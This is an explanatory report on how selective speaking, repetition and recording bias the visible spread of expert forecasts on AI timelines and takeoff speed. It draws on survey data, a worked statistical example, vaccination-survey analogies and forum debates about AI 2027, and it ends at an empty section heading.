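# Selection bias in public expert commentary on AI timelines and takeoff speed

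## What does it mean to say that visible expert opinion on AI is selected?

Public commentary on artificial intelligence (AI) has selection bias when experts' views affect whether they speak, so that published opinions differ from those of experts as a whole. This report covers forecasts of when AI will match human workers and how fast it will improve after that. Officials, investors and journalists use these forecasts and mostly learn of them from the people who volunteer them.

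Only a few people are prominent in the public debate about AI. Bloomberg's September 2026 overview of the debate over AI's dangers, which Insider.gr ran in Greek as *Bloomberg*, includes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is also a regular in the debate. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

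The field is far larger than the group of experts whose opinions are visible. For a 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected about 21,800 names from six leading AI publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. According to the *FAQ* on the method from AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, that was everyone from those venues whose contact details the team could find. Of the 2,778 who replied, only 7.6 percent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Probably few of the others had ever published a predicted date.

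### Timelines and takeoff speed

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. Ideally it is a probability distribution, since few people who have thought about it expect it in one particular year. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045 in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten.

Those years are hard to interpret without the milestone they refer to. Alexander's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He separately gives even odds that it would then take less than ten years for AI to actually be doing half of those jobs. Someone who shared all his beliefs but took "advanced AI" to mean AI that is already doing half the work would therefore name a year in the 2040s, and would seem to disagree with him by about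 a decade.

Survey questions produce the same effect on a larger scale. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two milestones sound almost identical, yet the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for the occupations. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates had moved to 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that round. Nobody has fully explained the gap, but it means two commentators can accurately cite "what AI researchers think" and give dates more than half a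 century apart.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or how sharply technical progress accelerates once AI does the research. People use the term both ways, and the two can happen at different speeds. Grace and colleagues asked about both. The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within the same two years. Within thirty years, the figures were 80 and 60 percent. Someone who expects HLMI in 2040, a sharp acceleration of technology by 2045, and AI that is far better than humans at every profession only by 2060 could describe the takeoff as taking either five years or twenty.

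### Which experts?

The target population is the group of experts whose opinions one wants to describe. The visible distribution is the spread of estimates an outsider can find in public statements. To call visible opinion selected is to compare the two, so the claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies the target population.

If the relevant population is everyone who has recently published at the leading AI venues, the natural comparison for public forecasts is the survey median for HLMI, which is 2042 in the latest round. That median is a weaker guide to the views of staff at the leading laboratories. Portfolio notes that the survey team thinks these staff are probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which the team draws its names.

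The limited evidence available suggests that laboratory staff hold different views from other experts. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier laboratories. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how views are distributed, but they do indicate which group is more sceptical. Similarly, the median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio. A chief executive's forecast could therefore be quite unrepresentative of published AI researchers but typical of the people who build the largest models.

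AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from advanced systems, are a third possible population, and one that is harder to pin down. When Grace and colleagues compared their results with earlier forecasts, the entries for "AI safety experts" were Ajeya Cotra, with a median of 2040, and Holden Karnofsky, with 2060. These are two individuals' published estimates, so they belong to the visible distribution of opinion in that community and don't show what its quieter members think. The whole community may also lean toward early dates, because a researcher who believes that human-level AI is a century away has less reason to build a career on its dangers. A complete census of AI safety researchers would therefore probably give earlier dates than a census of AI authors, but this difference would not be a bias for a reader who wanted to know what safety researchers think.

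Other groups give different answers. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years. In a poll of 103 AI researchers by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report. Those answers put AGI much earlier than 2042. But the Cybernews definition requires only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained human, the poll came almost two years later, and 103 people is a small sample, so we can't assume that the whole difference is due to who answered.

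The makeup of a surveyed population can change even when its definition stays the same. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those with one from North America. If the leading conferences accept more papers from researchers with Asian degrees, the field's median forecast could move earlier without anyone changing their mind.

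### Four points at which views drop out

An informed person's view appears in a list of forecasts only if it passes four filters: the person enters the field, the person states the view, others repeat it, and whoever compiles the list records it as a forecast.

People tend to join a field if they are hopeful about its progress. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives this as one reason to expect early dates from experts, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists it as a weakness of expert surveys. Polling the entire profession would not remove the effect, because the people who doubted that AI would make progress chose other work. This selection distorts the results if the aim is to learn what any well-informed person would conclude, but not if the aim is to describe the views of people now working in AI.

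Most of those who do enter never speak publicly. A public appeal by employees of frontier AI companies gives a rough sense of how few do, though it is not about timelines. In July 2026 the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied its list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. The appeal had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 signatories had added a public comment. So even among people who cared enough to sign, only about one in sixteen wrote a comment. This drop-off makes the visible sample smaller, but it biases the sample only if people's willingness to write is related to their timelines.

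Other people then choose which forecasts to pass on. AI Impacts suspects that publishers prefer books with more alarming claims, but people can also repeat a forecast for reasons unrelated to its content. *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, spread very widely. Qubit attributes part of the excitement to Kokotajlo's willingness, when he left OpenAI, to forfeit about two million dollars in shares to stay free to criticise the company. That is a good reason to listen to him, but it does not show how many of his former colleagues agree with his forecast dates.

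The last filter is the least obvious because it is applied by the person measuring opinion. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, bet Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a machine would pass the Turing test (converse well enough to pass for a human) by 2029. An early collection of AI forecasts included Kurzweil's position as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Both were claims about the same date, but only "AI by 2029" looks like a forecast. The collection also included several estimates of exactly 70 years. These came from a group whose members had apparently chosen between AI within 70 years, AI much later, and never, and only the answers of the first kind were recorded as predictions. AI Impacts points out that a figure collected this way depends largely on which year the questioner happened to pick. It has since corrected the collection, at least in part.

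Each filter acts on what the previous one let through, so a mild preference at every stage can add up to a strong one overall.

### Selection, misreporting and error

Visible expert opinion on AI is selected when the experts who speak publicly hold different views, as a group, from those who don't. If five of ten researchers expect human-level AI in 2035 and five expect it in 2065, but only the first five write essays about it, a reader will think that the field expects 2035, even though every essay is sincere. If all ten write, but two of the later group say 2035 because a funder would like to hear it, the problem is misreporting, and hearing from more experts would not correct it. If all ten write what they think and human-level AI arrives in 2090, the reader has an accurate picture of expert opinion, but the experts were wrong.

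People mix up the three most often when they treat evidence about accuracy as evidence about selection. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey participants who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The two groups predicted the developments of 2025 about equally well, with the later group ahead by a small, statistically insignificant margin. This helps readers judge whom to believe about the near future, but not which group talks more, because public forecasts could heavily over-represent one camp and still turn out to be right.

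Beliefs about AI are often unsettled, so the forecasts people give can depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half of their respondents to name the year by which HLMI had a 50 percent chance of arriving, and the other half to give probabilities for years the survey had fixed in advance. The 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Someone comparing a newspaper forecast with a survey median could mistake a gap of that size for selection when the phrasing had caused it.

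The distribution of opinion shifts with the wording of the question and may be wrong, but AI Impacts gives a reason in its FAQ to estimate it anyway: policy already rests on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever has to decide. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the survey median for a forecast with a track record.

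### Why the spread matters

A government that hears "experts expect human-level AI around 2045" will plan differently depending on how much the experts disagree. If nearly all of them say something between 2040 and 2050, it has time to prepare and a rough date to aim for. If half say 2030 and half say 2060, the average is still 2045, but almost no expert expects human-level AI then. The government should then prepare for 2030 without spending so much that it would regret it if 2060 proved right.

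Expert opinion on AI looks more like the second case. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (a set of famous open questions in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. The midpoint of those two figures, about 55 percent, describes neither group. A larger survey doesn't remove such disagreement. The 2023 HLMI forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 forecast, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger number of respondents. The additional responses made the estimate of the average more precise, but the individual answers had not converged.

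Disagreement between people is also different from one person's uncertainty. Alexander's distribution has 18 years between its 25th and 75th percentiles. A list that records him only as "2034" omits that range, and a dozen such entries close together would look like confidence even if everyone on it was very unsure.

Some public claims are about the extremes of expert opinion rather than its average. For example, people have often said that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction. To test that, one has to know whether a worried minority exists and how big it is, which an average can't show. Selection can distort this information. AI Impacts argues that people are more likely to state a view when they think others do not hold it, which would make both very early and very late forecasts more likely to be published than moderate ones. If people at both extremes spoke up equally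 often, the visible average could be correct while the field looked far more polarised than it is.

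## How can selective speaking shift the average and the spread of visible opinion?

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, split into five groups of 200 that expect advanced AI in 3, 8, 15, 30 and 60 years. Their mean forecast is 23.2 years and their median is 15. The standard deviation, a measure of how far forecasts typically lie from the mean, is about 20.5 years.

Suppose that experts are less likely to publish later forecasts. The speaking rate, the probability that an expert with a given view publishes it, is 10 percent for the 3-year group and 5, 3, 2 and 1 percent for the successively later groups. Forty-two people speak, and their forecasts have a mean of 11.2 years and a median of 8, so someone who read all of them would think the field expects AI about twelve years sooner than it does. The table compares this pattern with two others. All the rates are invented, since nobody has measured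 the real ones.

| Years until AI | All experts | Speakers if early forecasters speak most | Speakers if both extremes speak most | Speakers if moderates speak most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 2 (1%) |
| 8 | 200 | 10 (5%) | 4 (2%) | 10 (5%) |
| 15 | 200 | 6 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 20 (10%) |
| 30 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) | 10 (5%) |
| 60 | 200 | 2 (1%) | 20 (10%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 42 | 50 | 44 |
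| Mean | 23.2 | 11.2 | 28.8 | 18.3 |
| Median | 15 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Standard deviation | 20.5 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 12.2 |

### The error in the average

Write f(y) for the share of experts whose forecast is y years, p(y) for their speaking rate, and E[p] for the average speaking rate across the whole field. The share of visible forecasts that equal y is then

g(y) = p(y) f(y) / E[p]

Dividing by E[p] makes the visible shares add up to one. When early forecasters speak most, E[p] is 4.2 percent, so the 3-year group's visible share is 10% × 20% / 4.2%, or about 48 percent, although the group is only a fifth of the field. The 60-year group is just as large, but its visible share is less than 5 percent.

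To get the visible mean, multiply each forecast by its visible share and add up the results, which gives E[py] / E[p]. Subtracting the true mean, E[y], leaves the error:

error in the mean = (E[py] − E[p] E[y]) / E[p] = Cov(p, y) / E[p]

The covariance of speaking rate and forecast, Cov(p, y), is negative if people with early forecasts speak more, positive if people with late forecasts do, and zero if the two have no linear relationship. In the example it is −0.504, and dividing by 0.042 gives −12.0 years.

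Only the ratios between the speaking rates affect this error. If every group spoke ten times as often, 420 people would publish forecasts and their mean would still be 11.2 years, so more commentary doesn't necessarily make visible opinion more representative. Professors could also publish ten times as often as doctoral students without biasing the mean, as long as both groups held the same mix of views.

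Three mild filters are enough to produce a tenfold difference between the earliest and latest forecasters. If experts' decisions to speak, other people's choice of what to repeat and the compiler's choice of what to record each favour the 3-year group over the 60-year group by a little more than two to one, the combined ratio is ten to one.

If the rates are reversed, so that 1 percent of the 3-year group and 10 percent of the 60-year group speak, the visible mean rises to 38.8 years, which is 15.6 years too late, and the median doubles to 30. This error is larger than the one under the original rates because the latest forecasts lie much further from the mean than the earliest ones do. Many real distributions of timelines also have a long late tail, so silence among people who expect AI soon could distort the average more than equally strong silence among people who don't.

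### The error in the spread

When early forecasters speak most, visible opinion also looks more united than the field is: the standard deviation falls from 20.5 to 13.5 years. The same algebra explains why. Let μ be the true mean and σ² the true variance (the standard deviation squared), and apply the formula to each forecast's squared distance from μ instead of to the forecast itself. This gives

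visible variance = σ² + Cov(p, (y − μ)²) / E[p] − (error in the mean)²

In the example, the variance of the visible forecasts is 421.36 − 93.55 − 144.23 = 183.58, so their standard deviation is about 13.5. The middle term is negative because the 60-year group, which is by far the furthest from the overall mean, hardly speaks. The last term is subtracted because the visible forecasts cluster around their own mean, which differs from the overall mean.

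Selective speaking can also distort the spread without moving the median. If people at both extremes speak most, perhaps because they think their views are unusual, the visible median stays at 15 years but the standard deviation rises to about 26. The 3-year and 60-year groups make up 40 percent of the field but 80 percent of the speakers. The mean also rises, to 28.8 years, because 60 is much further than 3 from the median, even though the two groups speak equally often.

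If moderates speak most, perhaps because neither extreme sounds respectable, the median is again 15 years and the standard deviation drops to about 12. Forecasts between 8 and 30 years make up 91 percent of visible opinion but only 60 percent of real opinion. This pattern wrongly makes the field look close to a consensus, while the previous one, with the same median, wrongly makes it look split into two camps.

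### What 42 volunteers are worth

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error in the mean as a product of three factors. Give each expert a 1 if they spoke and a 0 if they didn't. Let s be the share who spoke (Meng calls it f), σ the standard deviation of all forecasts, and ρ the correlation between the forecasts and the ones and zeros. Then

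error in the mean = ρ × √((1 − s) / s) × σ

This follows from the covariance formula, because a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(s(1 − s)). The identity holds exactly, whatever people's reasons for speaking, but it assumes that the recorded answers match what people think.

For the 42 speakers, ρ is about −0.12, the square root is 4.78 and σ is 20.5, which again gives an error of −12 years. When so few people speak, the correlation can't be very large. Even if all 42 came from the 3-year group, it would be only −0.21. For this reason, Meng warns against judging these correlations by intuition, which would lead most people to call −0.12 weak.

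Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people whose average would typically be as far off. It is roughly s / ((1 − s)ρ²), which is about 3 here. The average of three randomly chosen experts would therefore estimate the field's mean about as accurately as the average of all 42 volunteers.

The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this problem. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the 42 forecasts runs from about 7 to 15 years and misses the true mean of 23.2. In a field of 10,000 experts with the same views and speaking rates, 420 would speak, and the interval would shrink to between 9.9 and 12.5 years, making the analyst more confident in an equally wrong estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox and illustrates it with the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald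 Trump and saying so in a large survey. Even with a correlation that small, responses from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

The identity also applies to other features of opinion that can be written as averages, such as the share of experts whose forecasts fall below some cut-off. For instance, when experts with early forecasts speak most, the share who expect AI within 8 years appears to be 71 percent when it is really 40 percent. The identity doesn't cover minimums and maximums, and Meng describes defining a comparable measure for them as an open problem. It therefore can't be used to calculate how far the earliest published forecast is from the earliest one that anybody holds.

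The published forecasts alone are also not enough to calculate ρ. Everyone in the visible sample has a 1 for speaking, so speaking doesn't vary and can't be correlated with their views. The same 42 forecasts could have come from a field in which experts speak at the same 4.2 percent rate whatever their views, and 476 of the 1,000 expect AI in 3 years. Telling the two fields apart requires information from outside the sample.

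### Large surveys with a known answer

Researchers have had that outside information on few subjects. COVID-19 vaccination is one of them, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected records of the doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared those records with three online surveys of US adults. The Delphi–Facebook survey recruited Facebook users and had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 in each round. An Axios–Ipsos panel had about 1,000, but Ipsos recruited its members by post from a random sample of addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to those who had none at home.

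Axios–Ipsos, the smallest of the three surveys, was the most accurate. At the end of May 2021, the Delphi–Facebook estimate of the share of adults who had received a dose was 70 percent, while the CDC's figure was 53 percent, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos error was about 4 points in mid-May, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that, in April, the 250,000 weekly Delphi–Facebook responses estimated the national rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would. The CDC's records also contain errors, but even if they were off by 5 percent, the Delphi–Facebook estimate would still have been at least 14 points too high.

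Part of the reason was that people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were under-represented by nearly 20 percentage points in the Delphi–Facebook sample, even after weighting. But the Census Bureau adjusted Household Pulse for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Matching a sample to the population on such traits removes the bias only if the people who answer resemble those with the same traits who don't. A list of AI forecasters with the right mix of universities and companies could be biased in the same way, if the people at each institution who speak publicly are the ones with early timelines.

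Other countries had similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared a Facebook-based survey of about 25,000 people, which had an average error of 37 points, with a designed survey of about 2,700, which had an average error of 14 points. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with an official benchmark and found significant errors in 29, with 24 too high and 5 too low. Seven of the eight earliest surveys gave underestimates, so the bias can change direction even on a single subject.

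A sample that is nearly useless for estimating an average can still be quite good for comparing groups. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that their Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated vaccination but think the criticism goes too far. They point out that they built the survey to detect changes and compare places, and that Meng's identity measures only the error in a population average. By early May, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate agreed closely with the CDC's. That summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank states as well as the survey did.

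Even if public AI forecasts are wrong about the level of opinion in the field, their trend would match the field's if the bias stayed constant. If the bias changes, they can exaggerate or understate a shift in opinion. In the vaccination surveys, the bias grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May, and it could easily change among AI experts too. If the 3-year group's speaking rate doubled to 20 percent, the visible mean would fall from 11.2 to 8.5 years without anyone changing their mind. The bias can also change when speaking rates are fixed. If 100 of the people who expected AI in 60 years switched to 3, the true mean would drop by 5.7 years and the visible mean by only about 2.6.

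Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that people may answer inaccurately, in which case ρ no longer measures selection alone. With AI timelines, ρ would also reflect the large effect of question wording.

### Do readers allow for the missing views?

Selective speaking would not mislead readers who corrected for it. In *What You See Is All There Is*, the economist Benjamin Enke (2020) tested whether people make such a correction when it is easy. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn estimated their average. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could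 start, and Enke paid them for accuracy.

In one round the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. A participant who saw a 150 and guessed "above" would then see the other three high numbers but not the 50 or the 90. The four visible numbers average 130. The rule implies that the two missing numbers are both below 100, where the possible values average 70. Counting each as 70 gives an estimate of 110, which is the true average in this round. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden low number, so these participants had the same information without having to infer anything. Their median answer was 110. The median among those who had to infer the missing numbers was 120, halfway between the true average and the average of the visible numbers.

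Enke scored every answer on a scale from 0, for a full correction, to 1, for ignoring the hidden numbers. Across eight rounds, those who had to make the inference scored 0.49 on average, but among participants who used a stable method in this and two similar versions of the task, 87 percent either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Practice with feedback on six earlier rounds made no visible difference.

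Almost 80 percent of participants could work out the average of the high or low numbers when asked directly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. Many seem not to have thought about the numbers they couldn't see. In another version, the computer hid numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for, and many people still averaged only what was on the screen. Participants also neglected the hidden numbers more when the sets were more complicated, even if the hidden numbers were just as easy to infer. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average score from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

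Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from others' outcomes. The neglect was less harmful when different people's information was more closely correlated.

If readers of the 42 AI forecasts knew the speaking rates and behaved like Enke's participants, their average estimate of the field's mean would be about 17 years, midway between the visible mean of 11 and the true mean of 23. Hardly anyone would say 17, because some would correct fully and others not at all. Real readers have a harder task, since nobody tells them the speaking rates or even which side is quieter. But they can take longer than Enke's participants, who spent an average of 48 seconds on each estimate.

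## Why might forecasts of early AI be published and repeated more often?

One reason is that people prefer to state unusual views, whether about AI or other subjects. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more web hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", although most people probably don't believe in homeopathy. Doubters see little need to say so. Forecasts of AI tend to appear in books and articles whose authors want to say something interesting, so a researcher who expects AI at about the same time as everyone else has little to write about.

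The habit of favouring unusual forecasts is, on its own, a weak reason to think that visible forecasts are too early on average, because it also favours very late ones. In the invented field of 1,000 experts, the very late forecasts were enough to make the visible mean too late. Which forecasts seem unusual also depends on the audience. On LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI, a date in the 2060s would probably surprise more readers than 2030 would.

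Concern about the near future biases public commentary only toward early forecasts. People discuss AI's effects on society when they are worried about them, and worry rises steeply as an event gets closer. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years therefore has more reason to write about it now than someone who expects it in a hundred. Speaking rates would then fall steadily as forecasts get later, the pattern that made the visible mean twelve years too early in the invented field.

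### Ten books about 2050

The way people record forecasts also favours early dates, because they can overlook claims that AI won't arrive by a certain year. A careful compiler can go back and add such a claim if someone made it, as in the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, but AI Impacts points out that sometimes nobody has stated one.

Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will describe a world that contains it. The other five will describe a world without it and may never mention when they think it will come. If we use the middle of each decade as the forecast date, the five forecasts readers can find run from 2005 to 2045 and have a median of 2025, while the median for all ten authors is 2050.

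Every author in this example is honest, and the compiler has overlooked nothing. The 25-year error comes entirely from the books being about 2050, and ten books about 2100 would have revealed all ten forecasts. The same thing can happen in any conversation about a fixed period. If a journalist asks several researchers how AI will change the next decade, those who expect AGI within it can give a date, and the others will probably talk about something else. If a book about 2050 doesn't include human-level AI, its author may expect it later or may have no opinion.

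AI Impacts knows of no compelling reason for late forecasts to get more publicity, unless they are late enough to be surprising. It thinks these biases and the tendency of optimists to enter the field together make the median public forecast less than a decade too early. The reasons for these biases are theoretical, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

AI Impacts describes sincere people who differ in how often they speak. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made the more hostile argument that money and social pressure favour short timelines. An organisation can make a more urgent case to donors and investors if it says AGI is close. It can also decline to give its reasons, on the grounds that they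 would help someone build AGI sooner, and outsiders then cannot check them.

Taylor also thought that people who voiced doubts were penalised for it. Her example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had said for years that deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, needed major additions before it could reason. Other researchers criticised him on Twitter, partly for claiming credit for a familiar point. Taylor replied that if the point was familiar, it was a reason to expect AGI later, and that many executives and other non-experts who expected AGI soon had been misled.

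Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits. Another commenter thought nonprofits and academics had even stronger incentives than businesses to call a new technology dangerous, because people then need their advice. Alexander's main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about pressures towards long timelines. He compared her essay to explaining why people are biased towards the Democratic Party without asking whether similar biases help the Republicans. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

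Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts don't make one side argue the other's case. That is a fair defence of writing the essay, but a court hears both sides before it decides. A reader who wants to know which way public opinion is skewed likewise needs an estimate of both pressures.

Taylor's evidence about Marcus was also weaker than it looked, because at least one critic she quoted was not defending short timelines. This researcher replied that he was considerably more sceptical than Marcus, who in his experience was rather fond of talking about AGI in the near future. Taylor apologised for quoting him out of context and added a note to the essay.

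Another commenter said that long timelines were in fact the dominant view in the field, and linked to public statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Whatever pressure existed in 2019 had therefore not kept doubts out of public view. But these four were some of the most famous people in AI, so their statements don't show whether the pressure affected researchers with less secure jobs.

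Six years later, a commenter wrote in the same discussion that they had been much too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. They added that the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI, even if "AGI" was perhaps the wrong word for what was coming. This is a serious problem for anyone who took Taylor's essay as a reason to dismiss short timelines, but it doesn't show whether the boosters were over-represented in 2019.

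### Rewards for standing out

Economists have studied a similar incentive among people who forecast economic growth. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled forecasters whose pay depends partly on accuracy and partly on the publicity they bring their employers by being right. A correct forecast brings more publicity if few others made it.

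Publicity alone could split forecasters who agree into what look like rival camps. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe there is a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2030, a 50 percent chance that it arrives between 2030 and 2045, and a 30 percent chance that it comes later. Those who turn out to be right share a prize. If all 100 choose the middle period, each can expect 0.5 percent of the prize, because they have a 50 percent chance of getting a hundredth of it. The first to switch to "before 2030" has a 20 percent chance of winning all of it. People will keep switching until 20 forecasters say "before 2030", 50 choose the middle period and 30 say "later". Each can then expect 1 percent of the prize, and nobody gains by switching again.

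Laster and his colleagues tested their model on twenty years of US growth forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a regular survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. As the model predicts, these departures varied by industry and were largest among forecasters with the most to gain from publicity.

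Other rewards can make forecasts look more alike. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006) compares two kinds of reward. In a winner-take-all contest, forecasters exaggerate their differences, much as in the example above. But if forecasters want a reputation for being well informed, and their audience assumes they are reporting honestly, they gain by moving their forecasts towards what people already expected. A blogger competing for readers may be in the first situation, and a professor who wants colleagues' respect may be in the second.

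Neither theory implies that AI forecasts will be too early unless early forecasts have some extra advantage. One possible advantage is that they can earn credit sooner. A forecaster who correctly says "before 2030" gets the credit within a few years, while one who correctly says "2060" may have retired by then. Suppose the forecasters in the example value credit for the middle period half as much as credit before 2030, and credit for the late period a quarter as much. The camps then settle at about 38, 48 and 14 people. The number predicting AGI before 2030 nearly doubles, although all 100 still think it has only a 20 percent chance.

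Early forecasts also fail sooner, which could cancel the advantage if failure is embarrassing. But a commenter on *A bear case*, a LessWrong post of predictions about AI progress, argued that people can easily escape blame for false predictions and claim credit for true ones, which makes extreme forecasts a good bet for anyone who wants attention. The commenter allowed that Kokotajlo and others with very short timelines might still be well calibrated, and someone replied that the situation was somewhat symmetrical. The argument is based on how people behave in general, and there doesn't seem to be a study of AI forecasters comparable to the one of growth forecasters.

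In both economic models, published forecasts are distorted because people misreport their beliefs. The same rewards could also cause selection, if they encourage people who sincerely hold extreme views to speak while people with ordinary views see nothing to gain from speaking.

### Did *AI 2027* crowd out later forecasts?

In about June 2025, a LessWrong post called *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people who fear an AI catastrophe should reconsider their outlook if the situation feels much the same in 2028. The first reply came from a commenter whom another participant calls Oliver, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. He said that most people he knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that *AI 2027* was "particularly aggressive" compared with the median. The post's author, who had been part of the community since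 2011, answered, "I honestly didn't know that." Almost everything the author heard was about AGI in the next few years.

If Habryka was right, someone with fourteen years' experience of a community had misjudged what its members believed because they had seen an unrepresentative selection of forecasts. But Habryka based his range on his impression of the people he knew, and nobody in the discussion had counted how many members held each view.

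A second commenter thought the mistake was understandable. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, had reached far more ordinary readers than other forecasts. Both had their own websites, and *AI 2027* also had elaborate animation, Alexander's help with the writing and a YouTube video about it. The commenter attributed their reach partly to social media, where surprising predictions get more attention.

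Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines, but thought the bias was partly justified, because governments have to act now if AI is coming soon and have time to respond if it is coming later. He still expected many people to conclude that experts had confidently predicted early dates, and said he would be glad to help produce something like *AI 2027* for longer timelines.

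A third commenter rejected the justification. Even if early scenarios deserve extra attention, that isn't why they spread, so they are unlikely to get the right amount of it. In the commenter's view, readers should first correct for how easily some forecasts spread, and then decide how much weight urgency deserves. This seems right. A government can prepare hardest for an early date that it considers unlikely, but to do so sensibly it needs to know how unlikely experts think the date is, and it can't learn this from the volume of coverage.

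The disagreement also depends on whose views the scenario is compared with. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms, speaking for himself, described the scenario's timeline as close to the views of Amodei and probably Altman, and to forecasts on the public forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. So the timeline in *AI 2027* could be early among the people Habryka knew but typical among the heads of leading laboratories. The website forecasts are harder to interpret. The second commenter noted that Metaculus gave January 2027 for "weakly general AI", and that people often cited this date as evidence about human-level AI, a more demanding milestone.

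### What its authors believed

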